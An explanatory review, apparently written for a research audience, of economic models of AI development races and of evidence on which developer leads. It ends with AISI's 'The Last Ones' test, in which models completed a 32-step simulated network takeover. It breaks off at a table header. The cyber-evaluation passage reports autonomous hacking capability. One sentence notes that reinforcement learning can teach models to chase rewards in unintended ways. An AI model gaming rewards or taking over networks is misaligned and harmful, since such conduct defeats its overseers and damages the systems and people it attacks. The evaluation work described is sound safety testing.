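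Sharing technology can also get the follower to stop racing when paying it would fail. A follower that receives only money falls further behind, and once it is no longer a threat, the leader has no reason to keep paying. The follower can foresee this, so it never agrees to stop. Shared technology keeps it close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its promise. Stafford and Trager find that the deal can still hold even if the leader can't detect secret research, or if the follower can't see what the leader has discovered.

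But a follower that can resume the race is also a second developer close to a hazardous capability. In the example, a state that does research makes a discovery in 40% of rounds, and each new discovery has a 10% chance of being the breakthrough. Suppose the follower starts two discoveries behind and resumes its own research after the leader's breakthrough. If it had accepted the deal, it would need three more discoveries, which take 7.5 rounds on average. If it had given up at the start, it would need about 12 discoveries, or 30 rounds. The model does not include this downside of sharing because it ends with the first breakthrough.

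The objection is weaker if the follower would otherwise have raced. Its own research would then have kept it about two discoveries behind on average, and it might have won. Sharing is therefore most dangerous when the leader overestimates a rival that was about to give up. The model has only one follower, but the danger also grows with the number of followers, since each one could break the deal or lose the technology to thieves.

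The nuclear record gives both sides some support. In 1963, President Kennedy warned of a vast increase in the number of nuclear-armed states within a decade. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, although about 40 could build them. Stafford and Trager partly credit the 1968 treaty under which states gave up weapons in return for civilian technology. They also cite studies that found states were more likely to seek and acquire weapons after receiving civilian nuclear help, though one of these studies found that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely.

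Sharing only the safe part of AI may be even harder than sharing only the safe part of nuclear technology. An inspector can look for a plant that enriches uranium to weapons grade, but a model that helps defenders find software flaws can help attackers find the same ones.

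## AI races where developers trade safety for speed

A follower close behind can also make the leader less careful. Testing and building safeguards take time, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a developer that delays a release for more tests may lose market share to less cautious rivals. Firms in the patent models choose only how hard to work and when to quit, but developers in models of AI races also choose how careful to be, and each one's choice depends on what it expects the others to do.

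### Racing to the precipice

Many of these models build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In that paper, each developer has a capability c, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and µ. Each developer then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The developer with the highest c − s builds the first AI. The probability that this AI works is the winner's s, and if it fails, it causes a disaster that harms everyone.

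Building a working AI is worth 1 to a developer, and a disaster is worth 0. If a rival builds a working AI, the developer gets 1 − e, where e is its *enmity* towards rivals. At full enmity (e = 1), losing is as bad as a disaster. The range µ determines how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. If µ is 1, dropping all precautions raises a developer's score by as much as going from the lowest possible capability to the highest.

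Suppose nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. This was close to the real situation in 2013, Armstrong and colleagues argue, because researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be. All n developers then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one of them lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But it might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster for nothing. The gain and the loss balance when

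s = µ / (e × n),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With a range of 1 and full enmity, two developers choose a safety level of 0.5 and five choose 0.2. The risk of disaster is therefore 50% with two developers and 80% with five.

Now suppose every developer knows the others' capabilities, and the leader is Δ ahead of the second developer. If the leader chooses safety s, the second can win only by choosing safety below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth at most s − Δ to the second developer, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e) × s. The second developer therefore lets the leader win as long as s is no more than Δ/e, so the leader chooses s = Δ/e. At full enmity (e = 1), the leader's safety equals its lead. The lead averages a third of the capability range with two developers and a sixth with five, so the average risks are 67% and 83%.

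The risks are the same if each developer knows only its own capability. At full enmity, each developer then chooses a safety level of c/n, its capability divided by the number of developers, so less capable developers take fewer precautions. The three cases differ more when enmity is lower. The range is 1 throughout this table.

| Developers | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
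|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The risk is always lowest when developers know nothing about capabilities, including their own, which Armstrong and colleagues call surprising. Whether knowing each other's capabilities makes the risk worse than knowing only their own depends on the range of capabilities. With two developers, full enmity and a range of 4, the risk is 8% if each knows only its own capability and 23% if everyone knows everything. The risk is lower with private information because the winner takes risks only if it is weak, which requires both developers to be weak, whereas with public information they only have to be close in capability. Extra developers can therefore make a private race safer. With a range of 10, the risk is 1.3% with two developers and 0.5% with five, because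 five developers are less likely to all be weak.

In all of these cases, safety choices change the risk of disaster but not the order of the developers, so the most capable developer still wins. Developers that don't know anyone's capability, including their own, all choose the same safety level, which leaves their order unchanged. A developer that knows only its own capability takes more precautions the more capable it is, but never enough to lose its advantage. A leader that knows the size of its lead chooses the highest safety level that keeps it in front.

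### When developers' capabilities are correlated

The risk depends heavily on how independent the developers' capabilities are. Suppose each developer's capability is the sum of a common part, such as how well a method they all use works, and a part of its own. Like a shared delay, the common part does not affect the gaps between developers. If the total range is still 1 but only a fifth of it is specific to each developer, the average lead between two developers shrinks from 0.33 to 0.07. In the public case, the risk then rises from 67% to about 93% with two developers, and from 83% to 97% with five.

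If the common part is also equally likely to take any value in its range, the correlation between the two capabilities is 0.94. Each developer still has a 50% chance of winning. Assuming the capabilities are independent would therefore not change the forecast of the winner, but it would badly understate the danger.

The common part raises the risk only by reducing the differences between developers. If each developer's own part still had a range of 1, adding a common part of any size would leave the risk at 67%. Spillovers that bring a follower closer to the leader are dangerous in this model because they too shrink the lead that lets the leader take precautions.

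*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) identifies another way for correlation between developers' safety risks to encourage haste. In its model, two firms decide whether to launch an AI system now or test it for longer. The firm that launches first gets a larger share of the market, but firms withdraw unsafe systems, so this advantage over the rival counts only if both systems turn out to be safe. Correlation makes that outcome more likely and so raises the reward for rushing. If each system has a 20% chance of being unsafe, both are safe 64% of the time when the risks are independent and 80% of the time when they are perfectly correlated.

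Similar technology can also make firms wait. If two systems share the same flaws, each firm can learn about its own system from its rival's launch. When laboratory tests are poor, each firm may hold back in the hope that the other will go first. So Choi and colleagues expect similar technology to cause a rush mainly where the first to launch gains a lot and the systems are fairly likely to be safe.

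### Adding luck to the contest

The highest score always wins in Armstrong and colleagues' model, which is unrealistic for research. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, let the weaker side win by luck. They study two states, A and B, whose performance k is again capability minus safety, and use the *logistic contest formula*:

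P(A wins) = exp(m × kA) / (exp(m × kA) + exp(m × kB)).

The number m is the *decisiveness* of the race. At m = 0, each developer is equally likely to win, regardless of performance. As m grows, the formula approaches the original model, in which even the slightest lead guarantees a win. At m = 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning and a lead of 0.5 gives 95%.

Schroth and Szalay used the same formula for drug patents. There it came from a race in which each contestant has a constant success rate, which here is exp(m × k). The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) derives the formula in a seemingly different way. Random noise from a *Gumbel distribution*, a lopsided bell curve, is added to each contestant's score, and the highest resulting score wins.

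The two descriptions are equivalent. Let T be an arrival time with the constant success rate exp(v). The chance that −ln T is below some number z is the chance that T is above exp(−z), which is

exp(−exp(v − z)).

This is the formula for a score of v plus Gumbel noise, so the earliest arrival has the highest noisy score. *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions* (2021) explains this in more detail.

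The equivalence shows that the logistic formula assumes each contestant's noise is independent. Luck that affects all contestants equally cancels out, just as a common part of their capability does. But a forecaster who mistakes shared luck for individual luck will underestimate m. For example, if three quarters of the noise variance is shared, the standard deviation of each contestant's own noise is half what it seemed, and the true m is twice the estimate.

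The effect of shared progress on each developer's chance of winning depends on the formula used to model the race. Hirshleifer's *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* contrasts formulas based on the ratio of the contestants' efforts with those based on the difference. Suppose A has three units of effort and B has one. Under a ratio formula where each side's chance of winning is its share of the total, A's chance is 75%. If both gain two units, it drops to 63%, whereas a difference formula would leave it unchanged. A modeller who picks the logistic formula, which uses the difference, therefore assumes that shared progress doesn't affect who wins.

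With luck in the model, safety choices do affect who wins. Suppose m is 6, enmity is full, and A's capability is known to be 0.5 higher than B's. If both were equally careful, A would win 95% of the time. But a state benefits only if it wins and its technology works, so its best safety level is

1 / (m × the rival's chance of winning).

A, whose rival is unlikely to win, chooses a safety level of 0.58, and B chooses 0.23. A's chance of winning falls to 71% because its precautions use up much of its lead. The risk of disaster is 52%. If m is really 12 because most of the luck is shared, A's chance rises to 82% and the risk to 59%. In either case, a forecaster who looked only at capability would be far too confident that the leader would win.

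### What rivals know about each other

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that greater decisiveness usually makes the race more dangerous, because reducing safety then increases a developer's chance of winning by more. When rivals are evenly matched, lowering safety by 0.1 raises that chance by about 15 percentage points if decisiveness (m) is 6 and 2.5 points if it is 1.

They also find that Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information holds only in part. States that know nothing still run no more risk than states that know their own capability. But learning about a rival can lower or raise the risk, because states compete less when they discover they are far apart and cut their precautions drastically when they discover they are close. In the paper's illustration, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when m is above 6 and safer when m is below 6. As luck becomes more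 important, rivals that know they are evenly matched quickly become more careful, while a state that knows only that it is weak changes its behaviour slowly.

Precautions also weaken if the loser's tests can cause a disaster, because each state gives up speed for its own safety but gets only part of the benefit. When no state knows its own or its rivals' capability and enmity is at its maximum, states take half as many precautions if the loser's safety matters as much as the winner's instead of not at all. A second developer could therefore add to the danger even before it reaches the hazardous capability, by making the first less careful.

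Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with past technology races. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and would soon have hundreds. The United States built its own quickly, and by 1961, when it learned of its mistake, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Early research on the atomic bomb fits their claim about decisiveness. American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission when nobody knew how much uranium a bomb would need. By 1942, the path to a bomb was clearer and the United States was spending heavily on speed.

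These cases are weak tests of the model. The number of missiles a country builds measures its effort better than its carelessness, and the United States entered the Second World War between the early fission papers and the rush to build a bomb. Emery-Xu and colleagues also chose the cases to illustrate their theory, so other races might fit it less well.

### Racing and pacing

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, developers choose their level of safety once and can't respond to what the others do. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026), two firms watch each other and can change speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a constant rate, slower than a firm's full speed. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, there is a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits.

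The firms may settle into *racing*, in which both always go at full speed, or into *pacing*. Under pacing, the leader stops at a certain distance ahead of safety research and waits for either safety research or its rival to catch up. The follower keeps going at full speed until it catches up with the leader. Unless they are already too far ahead of safety research, the two firms then wait for it and advance at its speed.

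Only racing can last when the risk of disaster is low, and only pacing, where firms slow down to match safety research, can last when it is high. In between, either is possible, depending on what each firm expects of the other. For example, suppose both firms' profits would grow by 20% a year if they raced, and safety research advances at half their full speed. Pacing would halve that growth, so they are jointly better off racing if the risk of disaster is below 10% a year. Above that, both would gain from pacing, but they may still race because neither wants to slow down alone. The firms count only their own lost profits, so they tolerate more risk than society would.

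When developers adjust their speed in response to each other, their arrival times become linked, even if they face no common technical difficulties and learn nothing from each other. Suppose the leader is three months ahead. If both firms race, the lead stays at three months. If the leader pauses until its rival catches up, they reach the next threshold together. The pause removes the period when only one developer has the capability, but it also means safety research is further along when they reach it.

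AI developers' unreleased models hide their progress from rivals, which makes it harder for them all to keep to a slower pace. Suppose a firm's internal models become visible to its rival only after three months. If the firm secretly works at full speed while the rival works at half speed, it gains a lead of six weeks' work before the rival can react. A longer delay allows a larger lead, which makes secretly speeding up more tempting.

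In an earlier model by the same economists, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, July 2026), a firm that stops can never restart. If each firm would immediately see the other stop, and each knows the other is rational, both stop before the technology passes a certain level. If they would find out too slowly, they may race until a disaster occurs. Faster detection doesn't always help, because each firm would rather stop second. When firms only partly trust each other, it can encourage both to wait for the other to stop first.

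A leader's pause can also let the follower win. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models two countries that each choose to pause or race, where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and a catastrophe can be worse than losing. If the catastrophe is bad enough, both countries pause out of self-interest. But at some intermediate levels of severity, the front-runner pauses and the country behind keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models states that can deploy a technology before they understand its risks, a follower that is only moderately hostile or not very capable won't use the risky technology unless it catches up.

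### Whether more developers make the race riskier

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety while racing to build *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI tends to arrive sooner and with a higher risk of catastrophe.

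When the number of firms exceeds a certain threshold, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win (UChicago Harris, 2026). Giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but below the threshold it can also reduce the risk, because firms spend some of the extra resources on safety.

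*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses illustrative numbers to model how developers respond to an extra rival. The model covers the period from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. Developers choose how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable, and a logistic formula based on arrival dates gives each developer's chance of winning a commercial prize. A one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5.

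| Number of developers | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Gan set the model up so that three developers would take 18 months and run a 75% risk. Only the differences between the table's rows are therefore results, and they depend on many other assumptions. Even so, the table shows how badly a forecast can go wrong if it assumes the other developers won't change speed when one joins or leaves.

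A year before the AGI paper, Polborn reached a different conclusion in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025). In that model, players choose how far to push an unsafe activity, and everyone's survival is at risk if it passes an unknown threshold. Adding a second player creates the danger, but adding more makes everyone less reckless. The predicted effect of an extra developer therefore depends on how the model represents risk, and there are too few comparable races to settle the question with data.

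The models also disagree about how rivals respond when one developer slows down. UChicago Harris reports that if a developer credibly commits to slowing down, its rivals should slow down too. In Gan's model, the response to a small slowdown depends on the prize for winning. With three developers, the other two slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what each developer would keep anyway, and speed up if it is worth less. Slowing one developer can therefore make the others reach the capability later or sooner.

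Gan also finds that complete sharing would end the race. If every developer published its findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, so all three would choose the pace that is best for them jointly, taking 69 months instead of 18. This is compatible with the result that similar capabilities make a race more dangerous, because when developers merely start out with similar capabilities, a small sacrifice of safety can still put one of them in front. Real publication is slower and less complete, so it may bring developers closer together without removing the temptation to rush.

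### An experiment on falling behind

Experiments can partly test whether people react to rivals as these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play an online race game. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and earned more points. After the fifth round, the race had a 20% chance of ending each round. The player in front at the end won 100 points, many times what a player could earn in a single round.

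A winner that had chosen Unsafe could lose all its points. The probability of this was the share of rounds in which it had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 60%, a winner that had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing all its points.

Both of the researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and a separate test of their attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people, so any patterns they found need to be confirmed in a new experiment.

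The clearest pattern was that players copied their rivals. For a player who was level with the rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. That would turn a 50% chance into 65%. A player who copies an Unsafe choice moves at the rival's higher speed, so copying makes the two players' progress correlated.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it lost significance when the analysis left out the player's first-round choice. When a player had just chosen Unsafe and their rival Safe, the estimated effect was reversed, with each step ahead raising the player's odds of choosing Unsafe again by almost a fifth.

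The players risked only their own points, whereas a disaster in Armstrong and colleagues' model harms everyone. They were also individuals in a short game, without the regulators, staff or reputations that influence a company. AI systems may be a poor substitute for human players in such experiments. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that frontier language models followed more extreme policies than people did in the same game.

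## Who has led since 2023, and forecasts of who will be first

In most models of AI races, a developer's behaviour depends on who is ahead and by how much. Among real developers, the lead has changed often. In July 2026, Epoch AI published a record of which AI model had the highest score on its Capabilities Index at each date since March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The longest any model has led since then is 98 days, by OpenAI's o1. The median time in the lead was about seven weeks.

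### How often another developer took over

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024. Epoch AI's count is of changes in the leading model, including those where a developer overtook its own model. Grouping the models by developer shows fewer changes.

| Leading developer | Took the lead | Days in the lead | Leading models |
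|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | 352 | GPT-4 |
| Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | 40 | Claude 3 Opus |
| OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | 72 | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o |
| Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 84 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 194 | o1-mini, o1 |
| Google | 25 March 2025 | 22 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 216 | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro |
| Google | 18 November 2025 | 23 | Gemini 3 Pro |
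| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 187 by mid-June 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro |

The lead passed to another developer eight times, and OpenAI overtook its own model another eight times. Epoch AI counts one more leader, which may be Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic released it on the same day as GPT-5.3 Codex, and it scored 0.3 points lower. After Claude 3 Opus, a different developer took over every 17 weeks on average. OpenAI led for 80% of that time, Anthropic for 15% and Google for 5%. No Chinese developer has led, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind.

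A developer can be first across many thresholds by making one large advance, even if it leads only briefly. The top score rose by 35.5 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5.5 Pro. If a threshold were equally likely to lie anywhere in that range, the chance that an OpenAI model crossed it first would be 79%, compared with 14% for Google and 6% for Anthropic. Google's chance would be higher than Anthropic's, even though Google led for about a third as many days, because its models overtook the previous leader by larger margins. Two OpenAI models, o1-mini and o1, accounted for more than a third of the total rise.

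The same scores show how long each leading model after GPT-4 was out before another developer released one at least as good. The median gap was about ten weeks, and the shortest was three. The second developer wasn't always one of the usual leaders. For example, DeepSeek's R1 was the first rival to pass o1-mini.

### When the lead is too small to measure

In mid-June 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro led with 161.3 points, and Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5 had 161.0. The frontier had recently been rising by 14 points a year, so the 0.3-point gap was a lead of about a week. The intervals around the scores were far wider, from 158.4 to 170.3 for GPT-5.5 Pro and from 158.2 to 169.2 for Fable 5. These intervals overstate the uncertainty about which model was better, but even if the error in the difference had a standard deviation of only 2 points, the chance that GPT-5.5 Pro was better would be 56%.

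The order later reversed, putting Fable 5 first, because Epoch AI's scores shift as new results come in. Neither company had changed its model.

Many earlier changes of leader were narrow too, with half of the new leaders beating the old one by less than 1.7 points. If a model had to win by at least 2 points to take the lead, another developer would have taken over four times instead of eight, and Anthropic wouldn't have led at all before mid-June 2026. The order may also become harder to establish. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the capabilities most useful for AI research are getting harder to measure.

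The lead has kept changing since June. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July, its *GPT‑5.6* (2026) presented the model as better than competing frontier models, but Epoch AI's scores still put Fable 5 first a week later. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* dates the release of GPT-6 to early September. OpenAI regained first place with GPT-6 Astra, narrowly ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. By mid-November, OpenAI and Anthropic both had newer models. Willison (2026) noted that GPT-6.2 Astra scored slightly lower than Claude Fable 5.2 on various benchmarks. In early December, thezvi, in *AI #197*, called GPT-6.2 Astra intelligent but less useful in many ways than its predecessor, and still mostly used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

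All of this concerns released models. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi describes an unreleased Anthropic model that scored 62.8% on a test of whether it could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5. Tracking only public models can also miss a jump by their developer. A passage from Anthropic, quoted under *Over eight months of progress in two*, puts Claude Opus 4.7 only about one point above the trend its models had followed before Mythos Preview, so anyone who tracked only the company's widely available models would have seen steady progress.

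### Whether today's leader will still lead

A simple calculation shows how quickly a lead stops being informative. Suppose A and B are equally fast, and whoever is in front loses the lead at a constant rate of 1/7 per week, so that the average stay is seven weeks. Let P be the chance that A, today's leader, is in front t weeks from now. P falls when B overtakes A and rises when A overtakes B, so

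dP/dt = −P/7 + (1 − P)/7.

P starts at 1, which gives

P = 1/2 + 1/2 × exp(−2t/7).

A has a 66% chance of still leading after four weeks and a 53% chance after ten. The table adds two cases based on how long developers, rather than models, have stayed in the lead.

| Weeks from now | Equal developers, 7-week stays | Equal developers, 17-week stays | A's stays average 32 weeks, B's 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
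| 4 | 66% | 81% | 91% |
| 10 | 53% | 65% | 86% |
| 26 | 50% | 52% | 84% |
| 52 | 50% | 50% | 84% |

Seven weeks is too short for developers, since a different developer took the lead only every 17 weeks on average. But with either number, the leader's advantage is gone within a year, so if developers are equally fast, knowing who leads today doesn't help predict who will cross a threshold a year from now.

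A developer that is consistently faster than its rivals will lead more often. Between February 2024 and mid-June 2026, OpenAI lost the lead once for every 32 weeks it spent in front, while its rivals lost it once for every six weeks they spent in front. If that continued, OpenAI would lead 32/(32 + 6) = 84% of the time, and its chance of leading a year from now would be 84% whether or not it leads today.

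Seven changes of lead are too few to establish such a difference. On Epoch AI's later scores, Anthropic led for about 12 weeks in the summer of 2026, twice the earlier average for OpenAI's rivals. The calculation also leaves out the size of the lead, although a 6-point jump like o1's is harder to overturn than a 0.3-point lead. How long a developer stays ahead also depends on spillovers, which keep followers close to the leader and make the race look more like the first column.

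### Forecasts that name a winner

Forecasters have tended to favour Google, which has rarely led. On Metaculus' *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025), a question that opened in August 2025, 61 forecasters gave Google's parent, Alphabet, a 34.6% chance, OpenAI 21.2% and Anthropic 18.2%.

When success rates are constant, a developer's win probability is its share of the total rate. These odds therefore imply that Alphabet's success rate is 1.6 times OpenAI's and 1.9 times Anthropic's. The other developers share the remaining 26%, so their combined rate is higher than OpenAI's. The odds determine only the ratios between rates, so they would be the same if AGI took three years or thirty years.

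A forecaster can favour Alphabet this clearly without believing it is far ahead, if they think the developers' arrival dates are strongly correlated. If only Alphabet and OpenAI were racing, the same success rates would give Alphabet a 62% chance of winning. Suppose instead that each company's arrival date follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 18 months, as in the earlier example of a shared delay. For the same 62% chance, Alphabet would need an expected lead of about eight months if the dates were independent, but less than two months if their correlation were 0.95.

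These odds differ from the index's ranking. On the day the question opened, OpenAI released GPT-5, which led Google's best model by 3.8 points. xAI was second, Google third, Alibaba fourth and Anthropic fifth. A forecaster who went by the index would have made OpenAI the favourite and given Anthropic a much lower chance. The Metaculus forecasters weren't necessarily wrong, because they were predicting an event that might be many years away, and small leads disappear within months.

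The Information reported, apparently in late 2025, that traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, also favoured Google DeepMind in two markets on who would develop AGI first. These traders may have been following the leaderboard, since Google's Gemini 3 Pro led the index for three weeks at about that time. They also thought AGI was as likely to arrive after 2036 as before, which is a reason to give more weight to lasting advantages such as money and chips.

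FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to the *AI 2027* timelines, considers such advantages one by one in *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026*, written around the start of that year. It forecasts who would have the best AI systems at the end of 2026, so it covers a much shorter period than the AGI questions. It ranks five developers on five factors, with 1 as the best.

| Developer | Models | Data | Computing power | Talent | Automated research | Average |
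|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.0 |
| Anthropic | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2.6 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2.8 |
| Meta | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.6 |
| xAI | 4 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4.0 |

Google has the best average. It owns the data from Search, YouTube and Gmail and designs its own AI chips. But the author picks Anthropic, with Google and OpenAI perhaps tied for second, because he gives more weight to talent and automated research. He expects the winner to be the developer that speeds up its research the most with its own AI, and he thinks Anthropic's coding tools already make its staff more productive. He also argues that data must matter less than people think, since Anthropic had the best models with the least data.

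Anthropic comes out ahead of Google only if talent and automated research each count more than 1.75 times as much as each of the other three factors. Ranks also leave out the size of the gaps between developers, so a narrow second place counts the same as a distant one. The claim that Anthropic had the best models is the author's own judgement. On Epoch AI's index, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 5 points behind GPT-5.2 Pro at the time.

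The pick looked reasonable by November 2026, when Fable 5.2 was beating GPT-6.2 Astra on various benchmarks. This only modestly supports the reasoning behind it, because the lead can change within weeks. Separate evidence suggests that a developer can lead without the most computing power. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models used less than 10²⁶ calculations in training, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for xAI's Grok 4, which came out in 2025 and never led, is 5 × 10²⁶.

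### Comparing developers by perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed another way to compare developers. Developers first *pretrain* a model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, then train it to reason, write code or act as an assistant. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* argues for comparing models by how well they have learned to predict the next token. The measure is *log-perplexity*, also called pretraining loss. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower value is better. OpenAI tests its models on some of its own code that it kept out of their training.

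GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, which means it typically gave the right token a 37% probability. GPT-4 had 0.91. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76, or 47%. Pachocki argues that the measure has stayed useful for years, while benchmarks become too easy and need replacing. He wants developers to agree on limits based partly on perplexity, and not to cross each one until they have better ways to understand and monitor AI.

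Two developers' models can be compared directly if they are tested on the same text and split it into tokens in the same way. Microsoft can make this comparison with OpenAI because it has access to OpenAI's test data and uses the same tokens. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, as saying that the company's MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test. That is close to the score of the pretrained model behind GPT-5.6 Sol, so on this measure Microsoft had roughly matched a model that OpenAI released in July. For comparisons between other developers, Suleyman suggests measuring loss per byte of text on shared test data.

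Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed OpenAI's openness but argued that the measure has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. His figures can't show which company is ahead. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) reports that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable.

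The strongest objection is that loss leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. IT之家 reports Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models, which uses Anthropic's version of the capabilities index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores are 22 points apart, which is about 19 months of progress at the frontier's recent speed. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of this difference to reinforcement learning. A ranking by loss would also put GPT-4.5 ahead of o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130 and 140.

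OpenAI acknowledges that teaching a model to reason at length makes it much more capable without lowering its perplexity. thezvi infers from OpenAI's curve that nearly all of its progress between 2023 and late 2025, apart from GPT-4.5, came after pretraining. Loss would have been a poor guide to which developer led the index in those years. It may be a better guide now, because OpenAI's loss has fallen steeply in 2026.

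Kaplan warns that loss is easy to manipulate, and that limiting it could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which can teach models to chase rewards in unintended ways. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports an objection from Google DeepMind researchers that a low perplexity score doesn't prove a model is accurate.

Even a perfectly comparable measure of loss would not show which developer is closest to a particular hazardous capability, because nobody knows in advance what loss that capability requires. Pachocki writes that it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which level of loss. He expects more transformative abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. He says that developers may not be testing for them yet.

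## The first AI to complete a simulated network takeover, April 2026

A fixed test can show which model first passes a particular threshold, which a general index or a loss curve cannot. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has such a test for hacking, called "The Last Ones". It simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. No model had done so until April 2026, when models from two developers completed it within weeks of each other.

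### The exercise and its results

The model starts inside the network without any passwords and works alone, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Nobody defends the network, and actions that would set off an alarm carry no penalty. Completing the exercise therefore shows that a model can take over a small, weakly defended network once it has access. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* leaves open whether the model could do the same to a well-defended one.

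Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. In AISI's test, it completed the simulated network takeover in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, and AISI reported on 30 April that the model had succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts.

AISI also sets tasks that each test a single skill. On the expert-level ones, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The difference was within the margin of error, and AISI had given Mythos Preview 73% in its first report. Both models scored well above GPT-5.4's 52.4%.

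In mid-May, AISI's post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to finish "Cooling Tower", a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. The post lists three completions of The Last Ones for GPT-5.5 instead of two.

| Model | Announced or released | Completions of The Last Ones | Average steps |
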